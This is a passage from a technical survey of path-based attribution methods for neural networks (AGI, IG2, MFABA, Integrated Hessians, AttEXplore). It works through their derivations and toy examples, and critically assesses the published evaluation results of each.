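With uniform sampling, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$, so gradients near the input count most and those near the original baseline hardly count. Users can therefore skip the random sampling and compute one weighted sum, with the same amount of computation as IG. For smooth models, the error of that sum shrinks as $1/m$ with $m$ points, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for random sampling.

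The scores now sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output at the sampled baselines, instead of $F(x) - F(x')$. In the one-ReLU example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the score falls from 1 to 0.25 because all the slope is in the first half of the path, where the weights are smaller. Path-sampling therefore partly undoes IG's remedy for saturation.

Kamalov and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling reduces the variance of the scores to a third of IG's if each gradient along the path carries independent random noise. They confirmed this by adding such noise in 1,000 trials on three functions of three variables, where the variance ratios were between 0.334 and 0.339. But the weights shrink the scores as well as the noise. For a linear function, one of the three they tested, every score is half of IG's, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of IG's, so the noise is about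 15% larger relative to the scores. Path-sampling can reduce the noise relative to the scores only if the useful gradients lie mostly near the input.

For BIG, the reweighting would give the least weight to the gradients near the boundary, which are the reason for choosing a boundary baseline. In the earlier two-region example, it would change BIG's scores from $(2.8, 1.0)$ to $(1.16, 0.50)$. The first feature's share would fall from 74% to 70%, closer to the 50% that the gradient at the input gives. Expected gradients can include gradients from outside BIG's path, because its baselines lie on many different lines.

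## AGI and IG2: integrating along the path of the search

BIG keeps only the last point of its boundary search and joins it to the input with a straight line. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) also searches for adversarial examples, but it adds up gradients along the search path. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) proposed AGI in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* so that users would not have to choose a baseline or a path.

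### Explaining a class by its rivals

Pan and colleagues treat classification as discrimination. In their view, explaining why a network labels a photograph "koala" amounts to explaining what separates the photograph from every other class. They start from the fact that class probabilities always sum to 1. If brightening a pixel raises the probability of "koala" at a rate of 0.5, the other probabilities together must fall at the same rate. For the predicted class $c$ and its rivals $r$, this gives

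$$\nabla f_c(x) = -\sum_{r \neq c} \nabla f_r(x)$$

The AGI paper then assumes that the attributions against each rival add up to something equivalent to IG. The equation does not imply this, because it relates the gradients of different classes at one input, whereas AGI adds up the gradients of one class, $f_c$, along a different path for each rival.

The attribution against a single rival class can still be informative. In one example, the heat map for koala against toilet tissue highlights only the animal, while the map for koala against polecat also highlights the tree trunk, perhaps because polecats do not live in trees. IG does not offer this kind of comparison because its baseline does not represent any particular rival.

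### Straight lines in feature space

Pan and colleagues agree that the path should be as short as possible, since a detour might include information that separates the input from irrelevant examples. But they measure length in feature space, the space of activations in the network's penultimate layer. The mapping from pixels to these activations is highly nonlinear, so a straight line in feature space usually corresponds to a curve in pixel space.

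They use gradients to look for this curve. The network's last layer is usually linear, so a class score has the same gradient everywhere in feature space, and steepest ascent there follows a straight line. They say that backpropagating this gradient to the pixels and following it in pixel space produces the matching curve.

This last step fails even for a tiny network. Let the penultimate activations be $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2^2$, and let the score be $h_1 + h_2$. Steepest ascent in feature space always moves in the direction $(1, 1)$. In input space the gradient is $(1, 2x_2)$, and a small step along it changes the activations in proportion to $(1, 4x_2^2)$. This direction is $(1, 1)$ at $x_2 = 0.5$ but $(1, 4)$ at $x_2 = 1$, so the path bends in feature space too. AGI's path may be useful, but the feature-space argument does not show that it is the shortest.

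### The search and the sum

For one rival class $r$, AGI works as follows:

1. Start at the input, $x^0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradients of the rival's score, $f_r$, and of the predicted class's score, $f_c$.
3. Move every feature by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the rival's score. The step is $d^k = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla f_r(x^k))$, and the next point is $x^{k+1} = x^k + d^k$.
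4. Repeat until the network predicts class $r$ or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.

The attribution of feature $i$ against this rival is

$$\mathrm{AGI}_i^r(x) = -\sum_k \frac{\partial f_c(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\, d_i^k$$

The rival class's gradient determines the direction of each step, and the attribution is computed from the predicted class's gradient along the resulting path. The minus sign is needed because the search runs from the input to the adversarial example, while an attribution counts changes from the adversarial example to the input. If the steps are small, the scores sum to roughly $f_c(x)$ minus the value of $f_c$ at the last point.

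An ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes besides the one it predicts for an image, so AGI draws a random sample of them and sums the attributions. Pan and colleagues use 20 classes, with at most 20 steps towards each. Dividing the sum by 20 would make it an average without changing the ranking of the pixels. AGI then resembles expected gradients, with adversarial examples as the baselines and a separate path from each. One image took about 15 seconds on their graphics card, and they say running the searches in parallel reduces this to less than one second.

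### What the sign step does

Pan and colleagues derive AGI with steps along the gradient, but their algorithm uses only the gradient's sign. They take this from PGD and say it makes the boundary easier to cross. Using only the sign changes the attributions even for a linear classifier. For the earlier margin $3x_1 + 4x_2$ at the input $(3, 1)$, suppose the predicted class's score is the margin and the rival's score is its negative. The rival's gradient is then $(-3, -4)$ everywhere.

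Small steps along this gradient lead to $(1.44, -1.08)$ and give scores of $(4.68, 8.32)$, the same as BIG's. Sign steps lower both features equally. Each unit of movement reduces the margin by 7, so the search reaches the boundary after $13/7 \approx 1.86$ units, and the scores are

$$(3 \times 1.86,\ 4 \times 1.86) \approx (5.57,\ 7.43)$$

Both paths are straight, so curvature doesn't cause the difference. Gradient steps raise a score fastest for a given L2 distance, and sign steps do so for a given L∞ distance. This is why the sign-step scores match BIG's scores under the L∞ norm. When AGI and BIG give different scores for a real image, the norm may explain part of the difference.

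With gradient steps, a linear classifier's weights enter the attribution twice, as in BIG's squared-weight formula, but with sign steps they enter only once. Each sign step adds $\varepsilon$ times the absolute slope of $f_c$ in a feature to that feature's score if the two classes' slopes have opposite signs, and subtracts that amount if they have the same sign. In a two-class softmax network the signs are always opposite, so AGI never gives a negative score.

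The step size also affects the scores. With AGI's setting of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the search in the example crosses the boundary on its 38th step, and the scores are $(5.7, 7.6)$. They sum to 13.3 instead of 13 because the last step overshoots the boundary.

### AGI's own tests

Pan and colleagues compared AGI with IG and the plain gradient on 1,000 ImageNet images. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

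| Method | InceptionV3: insertion | InceptionV3: deletion | ResNet152: insertion | ResNet152: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 rival | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 20 rivals | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 rivals had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score on both networks. Pan and colleagues give the deletion scores little weight, because adversarial effects make very small values hard to interpret. But the insertion scores do not clearly favour a curved path either, because on InceptionV3 the plain gradient, which uses no path, scored within 0.024 of AGI and far above IG.

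Pan and colleagues also kept AGI's adversarial examples but joined them to the input with straight lines. Unlike the table, this comparison isolates the effect of the path. The heat maps became sparser, with high attribution scores scattered over the image instead of concentrated on the object. However, the paper shows only example images and reports no evaluation scores for this test.

### The dispute over AGI's path

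Wang and colleagues object that the path of a PGD search is usually "extremely non-linear" and complex, but they do not measure this. An erratic path still satisfies completeness if the steps are small enough, but its attributions could change a great deal after a tiny change to the input. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by AGI's developers, concedes that a slightly different starting point could produce a completely different attack path, but it gives no measurements either. AGI as published starts at the input itself, so for a fixed image only the choice of rivals is random.

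Wang and colleagues also say that PGD alone may not end at a close boundary point. Their results support this on CIFAR-10 but not on the standard ImageNet network. However, those results come from a PGD search restricted to small balls, and AGI's search has no such limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single AGI step on a 224 by 224 colour image covers an L2 distance of about 19, roughly 35 times the average distance to BIG's baseline on the standard ImageNet network.

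The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the objection. Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest altered input that receives the target label, but their algorithm doesn't search for the closest one. Such long steps also make completeness doubtful, because the gradient at the start of a step may be a poor estimate of the gradient along the rest of it.

Choosing the target in advance creates a further difficulty. Zhu and colleagues, who include AGI co-author Dongxiao Zhu, point out that a search aimed at one class can miss a nearer boundary with another. Suppose an input has one feature, $x = 3$, and three classes have the scores

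$$f_A = x, \qquad f_B = 2, \qquad f_C = 3 - x$$

The network predicts A above 2, B between 1 and 2, and C below 1. A search aimed at C lowers $x$ from 3 to 1 and passes through B's region. The score of A falls by 2 on the way, and half of that fall happens after the network stops predicting A.

Zhu and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but it is probably common on ImageNet, because a random sample of 20 of the 999 rival classes has only a 2% chance of including the one across the nearest boundary. This is a fault if the user wants to know what keeps the input in class A, and so has reason to stop at B, but not if the user asks why the network chose A over C.

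The charge by Wang and colleagues that AGI breaks symmetry is weaker, because an attack that follows the gradient keeps interchangeable features equal if they start equal. But the features must be interchangeable in the rival's score as well as the predicted class's, because the rival steers the search. For features between 0 and 1, consider the probabilities

$$f_A = x_1 x_2, \qquad f_B = 1 - x_1, \qquad f_C = x_1(1 - x_2)$$

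These always sum to 1, and swapping the features does not change $f_A$. At the input $(1, 1)$, a search towards B lowers only $x_1$, stops near 0.5, and gives scores of about $(0.5, 0)$. A search towards C lowers only $x_2$ and gives about $(0, 0.5)$. Summing over B and C restores equal scores here, but sampling only one of them would not.

Wang and colleagues also cite BIG's better scores for locating labelled objects. Those scores cannot settle the dispute over paths, because BIG and AGI also differ in baseline, norm and target.

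### IG2: a reference image sets the target

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) also integrate along a search path, but their search targets the internal representation of another image. They call IG2 the first path method whose path and baseline both depend on the model, although AGI already had this property. They did not compare IG2 with AGI or BIG.

IG2 begins with a reference image $x^r$ from a different class. Let $h$ be the network's penultimate activations, and let $D$ measure how far a point $p$ is from the reference in feature space:

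$$D(p) = \|h(p) - h(x^r)\|$$

Starting from $p^0 = x$, the search repeatedly takes a step of length $\eta$ that reduces this distance:

$$p^{k+1} = p^k - \eta\, \frac{\nabla D(p^k)}{\|\nabla D(p^k)\|}$$

The last point is the baseline, and the points visited on the way form the integration path. The attributions are

$$\mathrm{IG2}_i(x) = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_c(p^k)}{\partial x_i}\; \eta\, \frac{\partial D(p^k)/\partial x_i}{\|\nabla D(p^k)\|}$$

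IG2 is named for the two gradients it multiplies, so a pixel gets a high attribution only if it affects both the predicted class's score and the distance to the reference. In practice, Zhuo and Ge average the result over about ten references.

IG2's search continues past the decision boundary, where BIG stops. In the linear example, if the margin is also the network's only penultimate activation and the reference is $(-4, 0)$, whose margin is $-12$, the search moves from $(3, 1)$ along the boundary's normal to $(0, -3)$, where the margin is also $-12$. The scores are $(9, 16)$, which total 25 instead of BIG's 13. The first feature's share is 36% under both methods.

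Zhuo and Ge want a baseline that belongs to another class, resembles the input and looks realistic. They reject ordinary adversarial examples as usually unrealistic and say that their own baselines stay close to the data. Their claim about their own baselines is doubtful, because IG2 uses the same kind of gradient search that produces adversarial examples, but without the limit on distance. On ImageNet they report 500 steps of length 1,024 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Each step is about 4 units on a 0-to-1 scale, roughly seven times the average distance to BIG's baseline on the standard ResNet50. Nothing in the search keeps the image realistic, and an image can match a photograph's activations without looking like a photograph.

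Integrating along the search path can credit a feature that a straight path would not. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the input $(3, 3)$, IG with a zero baseline gives $x_2$ no credit, because $x_1$ is the larger term along the whole straight path. With $(0, 0)$ as its reference, IG2 first lowers $x_1$ until the terms tie, then lowers both features until it reaches $(0, 1)$, and $x_2$ receives some credit. A straight path from $(0, 1)$ would still give $x_2$ none, so the credit comes from the path, not the baseline. Shapley values with a zero baseline also credit $x_2$, scoring the features $(2, 1)$.

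### Which properties IG2 keeps

Like any path method, IG2 satisfies completeness in the limit of small steps, and it assigns zero to features that don't affect the output. Zhuo and Ge also claim implementation invariance and symmetry, but they redefine both in terms of the penultimate activations as well as the output. Two networks count as equivalent only if these activations are equal, and two features as interchangeable only if swapping them leaves the activations unchanged.

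The original definitions are stricter, and IG2 can violate them. For example, two networks can both output $x_1 + x_2$, one with penultimate activations $(x_1, x_2)$ and the other with the single penultimate activation $x_1 + x_2$. With input $(1, 1)$ and reference $(0, 1)$, the search in the first network lowers only $x_1$, and the scores are $(1, 0)$. In the second, it lowers both features equally, and the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. Implementation invariance requires the two networks to have the same attributions because their outputs are identical for every input. The first network also gives unequal scores to features that are interchangeable in the output and have equal input values.

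### What the IG2 experiments found

Zhuo and Ge tested IG2 on ImageNet photographs, questions sorted by answer type, maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, and celebrity portraits. The table gives their insertion and deletion scores, in that order.

| Data | IG, zero baseline | Expected gradients | IG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.476 / 0.205 | 0.557 / 0.116 | 0.656 / 0.115 |
| Questions | 0.937 / 0.159 | 0.940 / 0.141 | 0.942 / 0.140 |
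| Wafer maps | 0.829 / 0.061 | 0.883 / 0.038 | 0.898 / 0.036 |
| Portraits | 0.740 / 0.314 | 0.737 / 0.293 | 0.815 / 0.205 |

IG2 clearly beats expected gradients on insertion for photographs and portraits. The two are almost equal on the questions, and their deletion scores on ImageNet differ by only 0.001. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, has a better deletion score (0.029) than IG2 on the wafer maps.

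The most useful experiment for judging curved paths varied the path and the baseline separately on the wafer maps. It also included the path from Guided IG, another method that uses the model's gradients to choose its path. "Match with defects" measures how well the attribution scores separate pixels that experts marked as defective from other pixels, and a value of 1 means perfect separation.

| Path | Baseline | Match with defects | Insertion | Deletion |
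|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight | training images | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight | IG2's | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG's | IG2's | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| IG2's | IG2's | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

Replacing the black baseline with IG2's while keeping the straight path raises the match with defects by 0.113. Replacing the path as well adds only 0.004. The baseline also accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement in deletion. For insertion, the path contributes more, adding 0.056 compared with 0.013 from the baseline. Guided IG's path does worse than the straight one on two of the three measures, so an adaptive path is not necessarily better. Zhuo and Ge ran this comparison on one dataset and reported no margins of error, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

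IG2 also requires the user to choose a reference. On ImageNet images with a distracting second object, references from classes with a high predicted probability gave a better match with the labelled object (0.905) than references from random other classes (0.864). On images with a plain background, references from random classes gave the better match (0.781, compared with 0.755). The wafer maps have a natural reference, a wafer without a defect pattern, but most datasets do not. IG2 took 108 seconds on average to explain one ImageNet image, compared with 8 for IG.

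### Dropping the path

All three of AGI's authors later worked on Negative Flux Aggregation, which searches for points around the input where the predicted class's score is lower, multiplies the gradient at each point by the displacement from that point to the input, and sums the results. It uses no path or chosen baseline. Li and colleagues describe the points as lying on a small sphere of radius 0.1, but their algorithm moves every feature by 0.1, which puts each point about 39 units away in a 224 by 224 colour image. On 5,000 ImageNet images with InceptionV3, a single point gave an insertion score of 0.544 and a deletion score of 0.048, compared with AGI's 0.480 and 0.059. Twenty points raised insertion to 0.625 but worsened deletion to 0.068. The single-point version beat AGI on both tests without an integral or a guarantee of completeness, so good scores on them do not require integration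 along the search path.

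## MFABA: a second-order expansion along the path of the search

Like AGI, MFABA (More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution) adds up gradients along a search path, but both the search and the sum are different. Zhu and colleagues published it in the AAAI proceedings in March 2024. The search has no target class. It increases the classifier's loss and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. The sum comes from a second-order Taylor expansion, which Zhu and colleagues say captures the nonlinear effects of features better than a first-order one.

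### From a Taylor expansion to an average of gradients

The loss is the quantity that training minimises. For a classifier it is usually $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the softmax probability of the correct class, so it rises as the network becomes less sure of that class. The search works as follows:

1. Start at the input, $x^0 = x$, and compute the gradient of the loss, $g^0$.
2. Take a short step $d^k$ that raises the loss, which leads to $x^{k+1} = x^k + d^k$, and compute the gradient there.
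3. Repeat until the predicted class changes, or for at most 50 steps.

For each step, a second-order expansion estimates the new loss from the slopes and curvature at the old point:

$$L(x^{k+1}) \approx L(x^k) + \sum_i g_i^k d_i^k + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \sum_j d_i^k H_{ij}^k d_j^k$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives $\partial^2 L / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. For a 224 by 224 colour image it has about 23 billion entries, so computing it is impractical. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that multiplying the Hessian by a short step gives roughly the change in the gradient over that step:

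$$\sum_j H_{ij}^k d_j^k \approx g_i^{k+1} - g_i^k$$

Substituting this into the expansion and adding up the steps gives the attribution:

$$\mathrm{MFABA}_i(x) = \sum_k \frac{g_i^k + g_i^{k+1}}{2}\, d_i^k$$

The scores sum to approximately the rise in loss between the input and the last point. The search has already computed every gradient except the last, so the correction adds almost no computation.

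The printed algorithm puts a minus sign in front of this sum. The sign is right for the softmax probability, which falls along the path, but would make the total negative for the loss. Zhu and colleagues treat the two quantities as equivalent because the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the probability multiplied by $-1/p$, which changes its length but not the line it points along. This equivalence holds for choosing the direction of a step but not for the scores, because $1/p$ grows along the path. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.45, attributing the loss gives the last gradient twice as much weight, relative to the first, as attributing the probability does.

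### The same sum as the trapezoid rule

MFABA approximates the path integral along the search path with the trapezoid rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each interval and multiplies by the interval's width. The rule assumes that each slope changes at a constant rate between neighbouring points, and deriving it does not require a Hessian.

A first-order sum uses only the slope at the start of each step. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives the error of such a sum for IG. To leading order, the error on each interval is half the slope's rate of change times the square of the interval's width, which is the term MFABA adds. The trapezoid rule already provided this correction for straight paths. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents an exact method for computing IG and uses it to test the approximations.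 The trapezoid rule needed significantly fewer points than a first-order sum to come within 5% of the exact scores, and the paper recommends it to users of IG.

A single step shows the effect. Let the loss be

$$L(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 2x_2$$

At $(1, 1)$ the gradient is $(2, 2)$. A step that raises both features by 0.5 increases the loss by 2.25, from 3 to 5.25. The first-order scores are $(1, 1)$, which sum to only 2. At the new point the gradient is $(3, 2)$, so the average gradient is $(2.5, 2)$ and the trapezoid scores are $(1.25, 1)$. These are exact because the slope of $x_1^2$ changes at a constant rate. If $x_1^3$ replaced $x_1^2$, the true score of the first feature would be 2.375, while its first-order score would be 1.5 and its trapezoid score about 2.44.

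More steps also reduce the first-order error. For the original loss, two steps of 0.25 give the first feature a score of 1.125, and four steps of 0.125 give 1.1875, approaching the exact score of 1.25. Because this loss is a sum of one-feature functions, every path between the same endpoints has the same exact scores. The second-order correction therefore reduces approximation error and is unrelated to the path's shape.

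The path matters for the earlier function $xy^2$, where the exact scores were $(1/3, 2/3)$ on the straight path and $(1/2, 1/2)$ on the curved path $x = t^2$, $y = t$. With points evenly spaced in $t$ on the curved path, the two kinds of sum give:

| Sum along the curved path | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 10 steps | 0.434 | 0.405 | 0.839 |
| Trapezoid, 10 steps | 0.500 | 0.505 | 1.005 |
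| First-order, 100 steps | 0.493 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Trapezoid, 100 steps | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Both sums converge to the exact scores for the curved path, and the trapezoid rule converges faster. MFABA's second-order term therefore makes the sum along that path more accurate, but a first-order sum with shorter steps would capture the same effects.

The correction can also work where a true second-order expansion fails. Inside an activation region, the class scores of a ReLU network before softmax are linear, so their second derivatives are zero. But the gradients at the two ends of a step still differ if the step crosses into a region with a different slope. In the earlier one-ReLU example, where the slope drops from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$, a step from 0.8 to 1.8 raises the output by 0.2. The first-order estimate is 1, and adding the true second-derivative term does not change it. The trapezoid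 rule gives 0.5, which is closer but still more than twice the true rise.

*ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later framework from MFABA's first author, uses only first-order steps in its general path method. It states the first-order expansion as an exact equality and concludes that any rule for choosing the steps preserves completeness, but this holds only in the limit of small steps. It also lists MFABA as complete and AGI as complete only "locally", although for a single rival class both methods approximate a path integral and become complete as the steps shrink.

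### Sharp and smooth steps

MFABA comes in two versions, which differ in how they turn the gradient into a step of size $\eta$:

$$d_{\text{smooth}} = \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad d_{\text{sharp}} = \eta\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

A smooth step, like AGI's steps, uses only the gradient's sign. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 changes as much as one with a gradient of 0.71. A sharp step keeps the gradient's proportions, so the second pixel changes 71 times as much as the first.

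For a linear classifier, small sharp steps therefore divide the credit as BIG does, and smooth steps divide it as AGI does. *ABE* defends the sign step by arguing that it changes the output most when no feature may move by more than a fixed amount, and that it is fair because all features move equally. The first argument depends on the norm, since the sharp step changes the output more under an L2 limit. It is also doubtful that moving every pixel equally is fair in an attribution, since pixels with almost no effect then move as far as the most important ones.

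Zhu and colleagues say the search usually takes 3 to 10 steps, and they set $\eta$ to 0.01. On a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a smooth step then covers an L2 distance of about 3.9, roughly seven times the average distance to BIG's baseline on the standard ResNet50. Ten sharp steps would cover at most 0.1, less than a fifth of that average distance. Their implementation probably scales the sharp steps differently, because otherwise many of these searches would stop well short of the boundary.

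### The completeness error

With so few steps, the summation rule can make a noticeable difference. Zhu and colleagues compared MFABA with a "vanilla" variant that uses the first-order sum, and reported an error rate for each:

| Data and network | First-order | MFABA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.02058 | 0.01165 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.2613 | 0.01165 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.10221 | 0.04192 |

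The error falls by 43% on ImageNet and by 59% on CIFAR-100. The apparent fall on CIFAR-10 is much larger, but MFABA's value there matches its ImageNet value to five decimal places. One of the two was probably copied by mistake, so CIFAR-100 is the safest comparison.

The printed definition of the error rate is also wrong:

$$\text{error rate} = \left| \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{MFABA}_i(x)}{L(x^n) - L(x^0)} \right|$$

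If the attributions were exact, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the error rate would be 1, not 0. Zhu and colleagues must have computed something else, perhaps the ratio's distance from 1. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a clearer measure for its own method. It takes the difference between the two quantities, as in Cui and Fan's attribution error, so an exact result scores zero.

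A smaller completeness error shows that the sum is closer to the integral, whatever the precise formula was. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a Riemann sum on IG's straight path, the completeness error equals the numerical error in the total. The proof uses only the chain rule, so the same reasoning applies to a bent path. Both variants use the same path, so the comparison supports the trapezoid rule but gives no evidence about the path.

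The gain is also modest when measured in computation. If the first-order error shrinks in proportion to the step length, as it does for a smooth function, the vanilla variant would need about 1.8 times as many steps to match MFABA on ImageNet and 2.4 times as many on CIFAR-100. These estimates are rough because shorter steps would also change the search path.

### Points where the loss has not risen

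Zhu and colleagues make a separate argument against the straight path. They call a point "aggressive" if it lies within a chosen distance of the input and has a higher loss. Gradient ascent raises the loss at each step if the steps are short enough, so MFABA's path consists of aggressive points as long as it stays within that distance. A straight path to the boundary may also pass through points where the loss is no higher than at the input. In their view, the gradients at these points interfere with the attribution.

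Such points can certainly change the scores. Suppose the loss is $x_2^2 - x_1$, and a straight path runs from the input $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$. At the point $(t, t)$ the loss is $t^2 - t$. It starts at 0, dips, returns to 0 at $t = 1$, and then climbs to 2. The attributions of this rise are:

| Part of the path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (non-aggressive) | $-1$ | 1 | 0 |
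| Second half | $-1$ | 3 | 2 |
| Whole path | $-2$ | 4 | 2 |

Removing the non-aggressive half leaves the total unchanged, as it would for any continuous loss that ends higher than it began. A stretch of the path where the loss is at or below its starting level must begin and end at that level, so its contributions to the features sum to zero. Removing every such stretch therefore preserves completeness, exactly for the integral and approximately for a sum over sampled points. Also removing points for being too far from the input loses this guarantee.

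But the remaining scores can satisfy completeness and still be wrong. The loss in this example is a sum of one-feature functions, so every path gives the first feature $-2$. Removing the non-aggressive points changes this to $-1$, which discards half of a real effect. When features interact, there is no clearly correct way to divide the change in loss among them, and it is harder to tell whether removing these points helps.

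Zhu and colleagues' evidence consists of heat maps from a straight-path version of MFABA, made with and without the non-aggressive points. They judged the maps without them to be better. They do not report how common non-aggressive points are on BIG's paths, and they give no numerical score for the effect of removing them.

They also describe two approximations that place the points of the search on the straight line between its endpoints. One spaces the points by the distance travelled along the search path, and the other projects them onto the line. They compare these approximations with BIG, again through heat maps, and describe the result as similar to BIG's but less noisy. They do not compare MFABA with an ordinary straight path between the same endpoints, which would have isolated the effect of the path's shape.

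*IDGI* (2023) gives a different explanation of noise, which also applies to bent paths. Part of each step may run perpendicular to the gradient, and this part affects the scores without changing the output. For the margin $3x_1 + 4x_2$, moving by $(4, -3)$ adds $(12, -12)$ to the scores but leaves the output unchanged. Removing the perpendicular part would divide each step's change in output among the features in proportion to their squared slopes. For the input $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, this would change IG's scores from $(9, 4)$ to $(4.68, 8.32)$, which match BIG's. A short sharp step follows the gradient, so it has almost no perpendicular part, whereas a smooth step usually has one. By this account, noise depends more on each step's direction relative to the gradient than on whether the whole path is straight.

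### Scoring pairs of features

Although MFABA's derivation starts from the Hessian, its scores do not show which features interact. The second-order part of feature $i$'s score for one step is

$$\frac{1}{2}\, d_i^k \sum_j H_{ij}^k d_j^k$$

The sum merges the feature's own curvature and its interactions with all other features into one number. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) develops Integrated Hessians from IG, which keeps these effects separate and gives every pair of features a score.

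The method applies IG twice. With a fixed baseline, the IG score of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so IG can divide that score among the features. Let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the part of feature $i$'s score that this second application assigns to feature $j$. For two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

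The variable $\alpha$ comes from the first application of IG and $\beta$ from the second. Completeness holds at both levels, so for a fixed $i$ the scores $\Gamma_{ij}$ sum to $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$, and the scores for all $i$ and $j$ sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Janizek and colleagues call $\Gamma_{ii}$ the main effect of feature $i$, which is what remains of its IG score after subtracting its interactions with other features.

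Their clearest example is exclusive or (XOR), whose output is high if exactly one of two features is on. A simple function of this kind is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

With baseline $(0, 0)$, the output is 0 both when the two features are off and when they are on. IG gives each feature an attribution of 0 in both cases. With both features on, Integrated Hessians gives each a main effect of $1/2$ and sets $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ to $-1/2$, because each feature alone would raise the output and their interaction cancels the rise. With both off, all four scores are zero. Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern for a neural network trained on XOR, with main effects of 5.48 and interaction scores of $-5.48$.

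No method that gives one score per feature can make this distinction while satisfying both completeness and symmetry. Completeness requires the two scores to sum to zero, and symmetry requires them to be equal, so both must be zero. A bent path gives nonzero scores only by breaking symmetry. If $x_1$ rises before $x_2$, the scores are $(1, -1)$, which suggests the features have opposite roles. Integrated Hessians detects the interaction with a straight path and a fixed baseline.

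The same kind of score is useful for text. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

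Pair scores still depend on a rule for dividing joint effects. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Integrated Hessians gives $1/4$ to each main effect and $1/4$ to each of $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$, although neither feature has any effect alone. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) calls this a flaw and proposes a version that assigns the whole product to the pair.

ReLU networks also have to be modified, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, before computing the scores, and the network needs no retraining. They find the double integral usually needs fewer than 300 points and often only about 50, but the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. They timed the method on networks with up to 500 features, whereas a 224 by 224 colour image has about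 150,000 features and more than 11 billion distinct pairs.

The derivation of Integrated Hessians keeps the baseline fixed while the input changes, but the boundary search in BIG or MFABA may return a different baseline and search path for each input. To combine the methods, one could hold the boundary point fixed and apply the formula from there. The scores would then describe interactions along the line from that point to the input, without accounting for how the boundary point moves with the input.

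## AttEXplore: averaging gradients over perturbed copies of the input

BIG, AGI and MFABA all depend on the position of one network's decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues, who presented AttEXplore at ICLR 2024, suspect that this position is partly due to chance in training. Training images mostly lie far from the boundary, so they do little to determine its position. A search for the nearest crossing may therefore find one peculiar to that network.

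Zhu and colleagues take their remedy from transferable attacks. An attacker who cannot inspect a target model can build an adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. This works only if the example crosses both models' decision boundaries. Zhu and colleagues argue that an attribution method should also look for changes that cross the boundaries of several models, because its scores would then depend less on one network's quirks. AttEXplore has access to only one model, so it imitates others by altering the input, a technique they call model parameter exploration. Like MFABA, it searches without a target class and follows a bent path, in keeping with their objections to AGI and BIG.

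### Changing an input instead of a weight

Zhu and colleagues use a linear model, $y = w \cdot x$, to argue that altering the input is a way to explore the weights. With weights $(1, 2)$ and input $(3, 4)$, the output is 11. Setting either the first weight or the first feature to zero lowers it to 8.

The argument extends to the first layer of a deep network. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, then $W(Tx) = (WT)x$ for any matrix $T$. Transforming the image by $T$ therefore has the same effect on the output as changing the first-layer weights from $W$ to $WT$. Adding noise to the image has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases.

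It does not extend to later layers. The network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

never outputs more than 1. Removing the second ReLU raises the output at $x = 3$ to 3, which no change to the input could do. Networks from separate training runs differ in every layer, so altered inputs can imitate only a small part of the variation between them.

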